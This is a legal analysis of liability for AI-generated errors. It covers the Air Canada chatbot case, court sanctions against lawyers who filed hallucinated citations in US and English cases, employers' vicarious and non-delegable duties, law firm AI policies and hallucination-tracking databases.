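Much depends on who was in a position to know the answer. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own refund policy. The airline wrote that policy, so a passenger has no better source for it. The case would have been weaker if Moffatt had asked the chatbot whether a Canadian needs a visa for Brazil, because the authority on visas is a government website, not an airline. A patient who asks a clinic about its doctors' qualifications is somewhere in between, because official registers may exist, but few patients would think to consult one after the clinic has answered the question.

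The link in the Air Canada chatbot's answer is the strongest fact against Moffatt, and a stricter court might have given it more weight. The correct rule was one click away while Moffatt was deciding what to buy. But the chatbot's answer was complete, and nothing in it suggested that the linked page would contradict it. People follow a link when they want to know more, and Moffatt already had an answer. Rivers's reasoning seems sound for a passenger booking a flight on the day of a death in the family.

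A commercial customer with more at stake would have a less convincing argument that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. If a freight company committed £200,000 to cargo space because an airline's chatbot said the booking was refundable, a court might well find that the airline had made the statement carelessly but that the freight company had still been unreasonable to rely on it. The company has staff whose job is to read contracts, and it could have asked for written confirmation.

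## What courts require lawyers to check

Courts in the United States and in England and Wales expect lawyers to look up the cases they cite in court filings. A lawyer therefore can't defend an unchecked citation by arguing that it was reasonable to trust the AI, as a freight company can argue about believing an airline's chatbot. Judges enforce this duty through sanctions, and they have ruled on unchecked AI output in court filings far more often than in any other setting.

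### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's claim against an airline in the federal trial court in Manhattan. The passenger's lawyers filed a document that ChatGPT had generated, and neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find seven of the cases it cited. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the passenger's side to produce copies. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) recounts in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that the passenger's lawyer did not try to locate the cases, but asked ChatGPT to summarise them and filed what it produced. Castel described the legal analysis in that filing as "gibberish". Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) notes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that one of the invented decisions listed a real judge from her court on the panel.

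Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law, so nobody can base a legal argument on it. He also described the harm a fake does even when someone catches it. The other side spends money exposing it, the client loses whatever real arguments a competent lawyer would have found, and a future litigant may pretend to doubt that a genuine ruling is real. American appeal courts still quote this passage.

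The lawyers in *Mata* had stood by the cases they cited after the airline questioned them, so the decision left some doubt about whether a lawyer could be sanctioned simply for failing to check. Later courts have confirmed that a lawyer can be sanctioned for that alone.

### Existence, quotation, holding and record

A lawyer who cites a case is claiming that it exists, that it contains the words quoted from it, and that it decided what the lawyer says it decided (its holding). Lawyers also make claims in their filings about the record, meaning the documents and events in their own case. AI tools have produced errors of all these kinds, and a check for one kind can miss another.

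The leading English decision, *Ayinde*, concerned two sets of lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, heard it with another High Court judge. In the first matter, a trainee barrister cited five invented cases in a claim against a London council on behalf of a man who needed housing. One carried the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a statute required the council to house the man during a review, when the statute provides only that the council "may" do so. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

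The second case, *Al-Haroun*, was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The client had done his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp referred the barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators.

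False quotations are harder to spot because the cited case exists. The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) concerned a leasing agent who had sued over her pay and lost without a trial. In her lawyer's opening brief on appeal, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were false. He had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and had not read the cases. The court found that the appeal was frivolous, meaning it had almost no legal foundation, and that it broke the rule that a brief must support its points with authority. The court fined him $10,000 and ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion.

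In *Noland*, the agent's main complaint was that the trial judge should not have considered a second request to end the case early after another judge had rejected the first on procedural grounds. Her brief supported this with a false quotation from a 2011 decision that does not mention the subject, and California's highest court had ruled the opposite in 2005. The judges cited another court's observation that a model is more likely to invent authority when little real authority exists, for instance when a lawyer asks it to support an unsupported principle. Lawyers may therefore most need to check quotations that fit their argument perfectly.

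*United States v. Farris* (2026) was decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A court-appointed lawyer was challenging an increase in his client's sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. Every authority cited in his brief was real, but the brief contained three false quotations and got two holdings wrong. It said the court had reversed an increase of this kind in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. It also relied on a case in which the defendant had admitted directing other people, although the lawyer's own client disputed having done so.

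The lawyer in *Farris* had used CoCounsel, an AI tool for lawyers from the company behind the Westlaw legal database. The judges became suspicious partly because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They held that even a tool from a trusted legal supplier needs checking. The lawyer had spent six hours working on the draft, but improving a draft is different from verifying it. He could have edited the text around a false quotation without learning that the quotation was false.

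Errors about the record are the least discussed, and a search of a legal database cannot find them. In *Fletcher*, a case before the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, Judge Elrod listed 16 invented quotations in the lawyer's reply brief and 5 other serious misstatements. One of the quotations was a concession that the brief attributed to the other side. The brief also said that nobody had served a formal motion for sanctions, but the other side had served one at least 21 days before filing it. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 even though her side had already won the appeal, which shows that a sanction depends little on whether the false material affected the result.

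### What counts as a check

English and American judges agree that lawyers must check AI output against sources outside the tool. Sharp requires lawyers to compare AI research with authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, the government's database of legislation, or the databases of reputable legal publishers. She doubted that telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure would make a material difference, though a tribunal had earlier suggested that this could reduce the danger.

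Lawyers can automate some of this work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. The service will identify an invented case in seconds, but a lawyer still has to read a real case carefully to see whether it supports the point, and use a separate tool called a citator to see whether a later court has overturned it. The citation check alone would have caught the five invented cases in *Ayinde* but none of the errors in *Farris*.

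The California court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", which is stricter than requiring a reliable process. It is also more specific than the rules, which require a "reasonable" inquiry. What is reasonable would normally vary with the time available and the importance of the point, but courts have settled on requiring lawyers to read every citation. They can require this because the check takes little effort and nearly always gives a definite answer.

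A lawyer can still use other people's work. Sharp compares AI research to a trainee's, which the lawyer may use but has to answer for. She thought it extraordinary that the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had relied on his client for legal research when the client was paying him to provide it. In *Farris*, the lawyer left an unnamed member of staff to produce the AI draft, and the Sixth Circuit held that this supervision fell short of his obligations. The court did not criticise the paralegal in *Ayinde*, because she had asked the barrister several times for copies of the missing cases and had passed everything to her supervisor.

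*Ayinde* also places a duty on heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) and managing partners of law firms, who may never see the filing. Sharp called on them to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and complies with the duties that apply when using AI. She added that courts in future hearings of this kind will ask whether these leaders have done so. Professional bodies had already published plenty of guidance, and she considered the two cases proof that guidance alone was not enough.

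### How much fault a sanction requires

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal trial court certifies that, after a "reasonable inquiry", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The test is objective, so a lawyer who cites a case without looking for it breaks the rule even if they sincerely believed the case was real. When the judge raises the problem and the other side has not asked for sanctions, some appeals courts require more than carelessness before imposing them. In *Mata*, Castel found bad faith.

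Other powers have their own thresholds, and a court may use more than one of them in the same case.

| Power | What the court has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 38, US federal appeals | A frivolous appeal, whether or not the lawyer intended it | *Whiting* |
| Inherent power, Sixth Circuit | Bad faith, or conduct equivalent to it | *Whiting* |
| Arizona statute on unjustified claims | A groundless claim made without good faith, which includes indifference | *Kotchka* |
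| Wasted costs order, England and Wales | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary costs, where an order is just | First hearing in *Ayinde* |
| Contempt for false material, England and Wales | Knowledge that the material is false, or no honest belief that it is true | *Ayinde*, where the court did not start proceedings |

In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) explains why the Sixth Circuit needed two powers to sanction two lawyers who had sued the city. Their briefs contained over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. Rule 38 let the court make them pay the city's legal fees and double its costs for three appeals. Because the rule does not allow fines, the court used its inherent power, the authority a court has simply because it is a court, to fine each lawyer $15,000.

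The court had to find bad faith before it could use that power. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, the case must be at least partly meritless, the lawyer must have known or had reason to know it, and the lawyer must have had an improper motive. Bush found an improper motive in the lawyers' attempt to "force a result" that the law did not allow. That reasoning alone might support a finding of bad faith against almost anyone who relied on invented cases. But the lawyers in *Whiting* had also refused to explain themselves, and the court found that they had spent years harassing the city with litigation, so one careless citation does not necessarily amount to bad faith in the Sixth Circuit. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit relied partly on its inherent power without expressly finding bad faith, although it found that the lawyer had misled the court.

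Arizona's Court of Appeals came closest to treating carelessness as bad faith. Jeffrey Kotchka, who had no lawyer, was contesting the handling of his late mother's estate. Six of the eight citations in his brief were deficient, and two of the cases did not exist. He said that he was untrained and had not meant to mislead anyone, but admitted that he had done nothing to verify the AI tool's output. In *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, Judge Brian Furuya (2026) wrote that Kotchka's lack of intent was no defence, because accepting it "would legitimize reckless indifference to the truth". Under the Arizona statute, indifference to whether a claim is valid can itself show a lack of good faith.

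The decision therefore rested largely on Kotchka's complete failure to check. Someone who looked up every case and misread one would have been careless but not indifferent, and might not meet the statute's test. Kotchka had also kept his brief unchanged after his sister's lawyers pointed out the problem. His lack of training and intent did affect the remedy. The court ordered him to pay only the part of his sister's legal fees that the false citations had caused, plus her ordinary costs.

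English judges distinguish contempt from negligence more sharply. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had failed to make a basic check, but he did not know that the citations were false, so there was no basis for contempt proceedings. Sharp pointed out that one decision was wrongly attributed to the judge reading the papers, so a deliberate attempt to deceive her with it was bound to fail. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI to prepare the document, but the court thought that she had either included the fake citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it in her witness statement, and either would be contempt. The court chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and because there were open questions about her training and supervision.

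Courts almost everywhere have stopped accepting ignorance of AI hallucinations as an excuse. The lawyer in *Noland* said he did not know about them. The California Court of Appeal believed him but still fined him, because newspapers had covered the problem for years and the State Bar had warned about it in November 2023.

### Candour and the size of the penalty

Judges repeatedly raise or lower the penalty depending on how the lawyer explains the mistake. Sharp lists an "immediate, full and truthful explanation" among the factors for English courts.

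In *Fletcher*, the lawyer first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges asked which ones, searched the case summaries on the sites she named, and found none of the false quotations. She did not mention AI until they asked about it directly. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Whiting*, the court ordered the lawyers to supply copies of their authorities, say who wrote the briefs and whether they had used AI, and explain how they checked the citations. The lawyers replied that the order was void because a judge had not signed it. The court listed their defiance and their disrespect as separate reasons for a harsher penalty.

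The lawyer in *Farris* admitted everything at the first opportunity. The court did not fine him, but it still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

Lawyers' candour explains differences in penalties within a court better than differences between courts. The lawyer in *Noland* showed remorse and paid $10,000, an amount the judges called conservative, while the lawyer in *Fletcher* misled a different court and paid $2,500.

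Courts have good reason to reward honesty about false citations, because a judge who cannot trust a lawyer's explanation has to investigate every citation, and a quick correction can stop the false law from spreading. In *Ayinde*, the council's solicitor wrote to the law centre twice, and the reply dismissed the invented cases as "cosmetic errors". The barrister had drafted that reply, but the law centre's solicitor had approved it, and his inadequate response to the letters was one of the main reasons Sharp referred him to his regulator.

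### Why the Fifth Circuit has no AI rule

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practitioners, many of whom called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and put a reminder of this duty on its website. In *Fletcher*, Elrod concluded that the existing rules were well suited to these cases.

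A certificate might have prompted a few people to check, but it would also have given lawyers a reason to dispute whether AI was used. Under the ordinary rules, a court often does not need to decide that. The barrister in *Ayinde* never admitted that AI had written her filing, and the lawyers in *Whiting* refused to say whether they had used it. The courts could still act, because a false citation breaches the duty whether it came from a chatbot, a website or a colleague.

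### Opponents who fail to notice

Some judges now expect the other side to check as well. In *Noland*, the defendants asked for their legal fees after the court discovered the false quotations. The California Court of Appeal refused, partly because they had not alerted it to the problem and seemed to have learned of it only from the judges, and partly because they had filed no evidence of their fees.

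Another California decision, from March 2026, went further in a dispute between two former partners, Torres and Munoz, over visits to their dog. According to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing they were fake, then drafted an order that cited them as real, which the trial judge adopted. Torres appealed. The appeal court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put them in the order.

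In a Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, the judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but imposed no sanction because the lawyer had cited no false cases himself. That decision seems right. Rule 11 applies to people who present a filing, and Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a slippery slope. Punishing them would also make one client pay for the other side's false citations. Refusing a benefit is easier to defend than imposing a sanction, especially in the dog case, where the lawyer had repeated the false citations in her own document.

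Opponents who notice suspect citations can benefit substantially. In *Whiting*, a footnote in the city's brief first led the Sixth Circuit to question the citations, and the city recovered its fees for all three appeals.

### Counting the cases

Most figures about invented citations come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. He records court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, noting who used the tool, what kind of error it made and what the court did. Amanda Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026. Hicks, writing six days earlier, said that most of the decisions involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved lawyers. The proportions were similar in the American part of the database in June, when about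 60 per cent of decisions involved people representing themselves and about 40 per cent involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the Fifth Circuit's warning in February that the problem had "no end in sight" was too pessimistic.

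Some of the decline may, however, be due to delay in adding decisions to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026 if they cover the whole database. But the database held only about 712 decisions on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so more than 200 older decisions must have been added since then. The figures for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, and the third-quarter decline may turn out to be much smaller.

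A larger problem is that the database can include only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written passages, so the count cannot give an error rate or show that lawyers are more careful than people without lawyers. In the dog case, two lawyers and a judge all missed the same fakes. Errors may also be getting harder to detect. Elrod observed that nonexistent cases were being replaced by false quotations and misstatements attributed to real cases, which a careless reader is more likely to miss. American decisions dominate the database partly because American court records are easier to obtain.

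Counts also depend on what they include. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October 2026, 64 per cent of them involving people without lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that his list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved badly. Nor does an entry imply a penalty. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported from Charlotin's data that at least 24 self-represented people in the United States had received monetary sanctions, a small share of those listed. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. Charlotin's database is good evidence that the risk is well known, which matters for foreseeability, but poor evidence of how often AI tools make mistakes.

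### Businesses that owe no duty to a court

The strict rule for citations rests partly on reasons that do not apply to an ordinary company. Bush stresses that judges depend on lawyers to describe the law and the facts truthfully, and that false briefs forced his court to verify every citation itself. The California Court of Appeal justified its fine on the ground that it had spent time, at public expense, searching for invented authorities. A warehouse company that misreads a load rating does not burden the courts in this way, and it has not certified to a judge that it made an inquiry.

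Sharp said that lawyers must check AI research before using it in any professional work, including advice to clients. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence lessons from Ayinde* interprets the decision as reinforcing a duty of care to the client as well as to the court. Nobody in *Ayinde* was suing a lawyer for bad advice, so Sharp's remark does not settle such a claim. The earlier wasted costs order is closer to negligence, because such an order requires substandard conduct that causes someone expense. The judge who made it said it would have been negligent for the barrister to put AI text into her document without checking it. He could not decide whether she had done so, and he based the order on other findings.

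Other businesses can learn most from how the courts in these cases treated excuses. A company will struggle to defend itself by saying that it had never heard of hallucinations, that the tool came from a reputable supplier, that an employee spent hours improving the draft, or that someone asked the chatbot whether it was sure. None of these is a check against an independent source. An apology will help a company less than it helps a lawyer facing sanctions, because a court deciding negligence considers what was reasonable before the harm occurred. Prompt disclosure could still reduce the damages by preventing further loss.

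The duty to check everything is much harder to extend to other organisations. A payroll company that asks an AI system for the new minimum wage can confirm the figure on a government website in a minute, and a mistake could underpay thousands of people. It has little more excuse for not checking than the lawyer in *Noland*. A retailer that uses the same system to sort 40,000 customer comments by subject, however, has no official list to compare them with, and a complaint about delivery filed under "packaging" harms almost nobody. Requiring a person to read all 40,000 would defeat the purpose of using the system, and nothing in the sanctions cases suggests that negligence law requires it.

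## What the organisation itself must do

Suppose a clerk at the payroll company enters the AI system's figure for the minimum wage without checking the government website. The figure is 40 pence an hour too low. A client underpays 300 workers and has to correct their wages and pay a penalty. The clerk made the mistake, but the client will want to recover its losses from the payroll company, which has more money and probably insurance.

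Apart from any claim under the contract, the company could be liable in three ways. It may be vicariously liable for the clerk's carelessness. It may have been careless itself, for instance by never telling the clerk to check the AI's output. Or it may owe a non-delegable duty, for which it remains responsible even after giving the task to someone else. An AI policy, however good, is a defence only to the claim that the company itself was careless.

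### Answering for a careless employee

To make the company vicariously liable, the client has to show that the clerk was careless in doing the job, but not that anyone else at the company was. Good training and a well-written policy make no difference to this claim.

Banning AI would probably not protect an employer from liability. In the English case of *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had expressly told its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing the job it paid him to do, though badly. Similarly, a clerk who looks up a wage rate on a forbidden chatbot is still doing the payroll. American law has the same doctrine, often called *respondeat superior*, and American employers usually cannot avoid liability by prohibiting the conduct.

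Nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself. The UKJT drafters' reason, reported in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), is that the doctrine makes one person liable for another person's tort, and an AI system is not a person in law. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's careless use of the system, and Whittaker notes that the legal analysis is the same as for any other mistake by staff.

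Automating a job can make the same mistake harder to sue over. If an adviser on the payroll company's helpline carelessly gives a client the wrong figure, the company is liable however well it trained the adviser. If a chatbot gives the same wrong figure, no employee has been careless in that conversation, so the client has to show that the company was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the chatbot. A court could remove this difference by treating the chatbot as if it were an employee, but it would then need a way to decide when a machine has been careless. In England, the Misrepresentation Act reduces the difference when the false answer led the client into a contract with the company.

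### The organisation's own carelessness

A company can also be careless even when none of its staff are. For example, the payroll company might tell its clerks that the AI system takes its figures directly from the government, when it is in fact an ordinary chatbot. A clerk who believes this may be acting reasonably, but the company is not.

Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists professional failings from the UKJT Statement, several of which, such as skipping due diligence or testing, are failures of management. In health care, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an NHS Trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) must deploy only appropriate tools and train its clinicians to use them.

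A written instruction to check AI output is of little use if staff have no time to follow it. Suppose the payroll company's policy requires clerks to confirm every AI figure against an official source. Each check takes five minutes, and the company expects each clerk to process 200 figures a day. Checking them all would take each clerk more than sixteen hours a day. A court could find the company careless even if every clerk had signed the policy, because management should have known that nobody could comply with it.

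Failure to supervise can also be the main fault. In April 2026 Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in northern California, fined the lawyer Lenden Webb primarily for failing to oversee another lawyer at his firm, who had filed invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the case apparently rare. The lawyer in *Farris* had also supervised his staff badly, but he had filed the brief himself.

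The outcome of a negligence claim will depend heavily on records. Clyde & Co advises health-care defendants to preserve evidence of training, how they validated the system, its known limitations, and the extent of human oversight. English law firms have had particular reason to keep such records since *Ayinde*, where Sharp warned that courts would ask firms' leaders what measures they had taken.

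### A hospital's non-delegable duty

A company that hires a competent independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness, but an exception applies when the company's own duty is non-delegable. The leading English case is the Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), where a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that her school had left to an outside contractor. The court held that the education authority would be liable if the people at the pool had been careless, although they were not its employees, because the girl was in the school's care and swimming was part of the education it had undertaken to provide.

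Mandagere reports that the UKJT applies the same idea to an NHS Trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. The Trust cannot escape liability for harm to a patient by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is integral to the health care that the Trust has taken responsibility for providing. Mills & Reeve says that this discussion is new in the final text, since the consultation draft covered only vicarious liability, and adds that the Trust could claim a contribution from the developer.

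The drafters' other examples, as Mandagere reports them, are an employer's duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work, and the duty of those whose operations on a highway create dangers for its users. If the warehouse company in the racking example had hired a reputable engineer who carelessly took the load rating from a chatbot, it would have a good argument that the visiting driver should sue the engineer. It could not use that argument against an employee injured in the collapse, because of its duty as an employer. The payroll client probably could not rely on a non-delegable duty, because the examples mostly concern physical safety and people in the defendant's care.

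The law is less clear when nobody was careless. In *Woodland* the authority had to answer for the carelessness of people, and an AI system cannot be careless in the legal sense. Suppose the Trust chose a well-tested tool, its developer built it properly, and it still missed a tumour. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) interprets the Statement to mean that the holder of a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Clyde & Co expects a defendant to argue that if a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, there was no breach and the claim therefore fails.

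These views are compatible if the developer was at fault, because the Trust would then be liable for the developer's carelessness. If nobody was at fault, making the Trust pay would turn its duty into a guarantee of correct diagnosis, which hospitals do not give when human radiologists read the scans. A court could instead ask whether a competent radiologist would have made the same mistake. This test seems sensible because it would leave the patient no worse off than if a person had read the scan. However, the court would have to judge the tool's output as if a person had produced it, and the Statement does not bind a court to any answer.

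### The American signer's duty

American judges also use "nondelegable" for the duty of a lawyer who signs a court filing, meaning that the signer must make the reasonable inquiry personally and cannot leave it to a colleague. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a judge could sanction only the lawyer who had signed under Rule 11, not the law firm, because the duty was the signer's own. A 1993 amendment reversed this. A firm now shares responsibility for a violation by its partner, associate or employee unless there are "exceptional circumstances", so the modern rule resembles vicarious liability.

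*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Kansas, shows how strict the signer's duty can be. Five lawyers from three firms signed two filings in a patent case. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour. He put the authorities it generated into the filings without checking them, and did not tell his colleagues where they came from.

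Judge Julie Robinson held that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11. Two had never read the documents, and one of them was abroad on holiday when the team filed them. She pointed out that they could have left their names off. The local lawyer had read both documents but checked none of the citations, because nothing in them looked suspicious to him. She fined Seth $5,000, the two lawyers who had read nothing $3,000 each, and the local lawyer $1,000, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. The fifth, a junior lawyer whose seniors had told him not to review the substance of Seth's work, paid nothing.

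A hospital is liable if a careless employee of its contractor misreads a scan, even if the hospital's own managers did nothing wrong. In *Lexos*, by contrast, each lawyer was at fault for something he personally had failed to do. Adding five managers' names to a business's report does not automatically give each of them a legal duty to verify it, because no court rule attaches that duty to their signatures.

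### Two firms that Alabama judges spared

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner's claim against Alabama prison officials, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and did not check them. The federal judge, Anna Manasco, publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, including the leader of their practice group. She also removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She concluded that the firm itself had acted reasonably and did not sanction it. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it for research, and it hired another law firm to examine its other cases after the errors were discovered.

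Four months later, another federal judge in Alabama reached the same result for Gordon Rees, a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers. The case was *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, Inc* (2025), in the US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama. Cassie Preston, a lawyer at the firm, was trying to recover money for a company that had supplied services to the bankrupt hospital. She filed a motion containing false citations and quotations. After her opponents listed the errors, she filed two more documents with further mistakes and reused an invented quotation, attributing it to a different case. She told Judge Christopher Hawkins that nobody had used generative AI to prepare the motion, and later admitted that this was untrue.

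Gordon Rees adopted an AI policy in June 2023. It required staff to get approval from the IT department before using an AI program, and to verify finished AI-written material before sending it outside the firm. The firm issued a stronger version on 30 July 2025, the day after Preston filed her motion but before the firm knew about the problem.

Once the firm found out, it paid the $55,721.20 in legal fees its opponents claimed, without disputing the amount. A partner went through about 2,700 of Preston's documents to find her court filings and check their citations, and discovered another AI hallucination in a Georgia case. The firm assigned a partner to every case she had been handling alone. It also required lawyers to check citations in full or confirm that another lawyer on the case had done so. The firm called this duty non-delegable too, although a lawyer can meet it by confirming a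 colleague's check.

Hawkins found that the firm had taken "reasonable steps both before and after" his order to explain itself. He reprimanded Preston and revoked her permission to appear in his court, but did not sanction or reprimand the firm. The one gap he identified was that the firm had no record that she had acknowledged either version of the policy. He ordered it to send the current policies and his opinion to every lawyer and to obtain an acknowledgment from each within 30 days.

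A third firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 staff, reportedly escaped a penalty in late 2026, but the chair of its AI subcommittee had to pay $2,500. If this is right, even someone who knows the policy well may not follow it.

The Gordon Rees decision is weaker evidence of reasonable care than it first appears, because Hawkins did not have to decide whether the firm had been careless. He was acting on his own initiative, and the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, is one of the appeals courts that require bad faith or something close to it when a judge does so. He quoted the rule that a firm shares responsibility except in exceptional circumstances, but did not say whether the firm's reasonable steps counted as exceptional.

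Most of the steps that impressed him also came too late to matter in a negligence claim. When Preston filed her motion, Gordon Rees had a sensible policy, but she recalled only reading the firm's handbook when she joined and did not remember everything in it. She never consulted the firm's bankruptcy group, and the firm had no formal policy on referring cases to specialists. A client suing the firm could rely on each of these facts, but might not need to, because the firm would be vicariously liable for Preston's carelessness anyway.

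### When a firm has only a ban

The two *Lexos* lawyers who had read nothing, Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula, worked at the Texas firm Buether Joe & Counselors, which banned its lawyers from using AI to write court documents. They argued that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. The ban did not apply to Seth because he worked at another firm.

Robinson found a prohibition "without any training, enforcement, or verification procedure" inadequate. She ordered Joe, the firm's managing member, to introduce procedures to ensure that its legal citations were accurate, and to file a description of those procedures with the court. Seth, who had his own practice with one paralegal, promised never to use AI to find cases again, but she held that this was also insufficient. His mistake had been to use a tool he did not understand and then fail to check its output, and he and his staff would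 not learn to check anything by giving up the tool.

Her reasoning applies well outside law. A company that bans chatbots still receives work from suppliers, consultants and temporary staff who use them. If it checks important facts regardless of their source, it will catch many AI errors without knowing who used AI. Judges elsewhere have also demanded better procedures after a mistake. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm. In Pennsylvania, another judge ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

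Fines on firms are easiest to find in state courts. In June 2026 a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports that the lawyer's AI-assisted brief contained invented citations and inaccurate quotations, and that he admitted he had not verified it. New York's court rules let judges penalise a lawyer's firm as well as the lawyer. The firm's share was less than a quarter of the total, which suggests the court saw the failure as mainly the lawyer's.

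### Policies that staff ignore

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, apologised in April 2026 for AI errors in a court filing. The firm had a policy on AI use, but its lawyers had not followed it.

A policy that requires lawyers to check AI-generated citations shows care only if the firm's lawyers usually follow it. If hundreds of lawyers check their citations and one does not, the firm has probably taken reasonable care, although it would still be vicariously liable to a client who suffered loss. If lawyers routinely skip the check, the policy is evidence against the firm, because it proves that management knew about the risk and thought the check was practicable, which are two of the things a claimant has to establish.

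A firm may find it hard to tell which of these applies to it. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of roughly 440 lawyers whose policy required them to review AI output "meticulously". Several of its lawyers had published articles warning against unverified AI. One of them drafted a filing with fourteen fabricated holdings, and another court had already sanctioned her for using ChatGPT in the same way. More training on hallucinations would hardly have helped her, since she had written about them herself, but having someone else check her citations might have.

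That kind of enforcement need not be expensive. If a firm rechecks one filing in twenty, chosen at random, it has about a 64 per cent chance of checking at least one of any given lawyer's next twenty filings. It would also learn how often its staff follow the policy and have evidence to show a court. A lawyer with a previous sanction should get more than random checks.

The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that American claimants may cite a company's internal AI policy as evidence of the standard of care, and may treat a stated aim of following best practice as a duty the company failed to meet. This risk gives companies a reason to write vague policies, though having no policy at all would leave them in a worse position. An internal rule is ordinarily only evidence of what care requires, so a company is not negligent merely because it falls short of a standard it set higher than the law demands.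 Hogan Lovells advises companies to keep their policies realistic, match them to the risk and be able to show that they apply them.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar failure outside the courts. In 2025 its Australian business delivered a report to the federal employment department on a system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work, and it repaid the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000.

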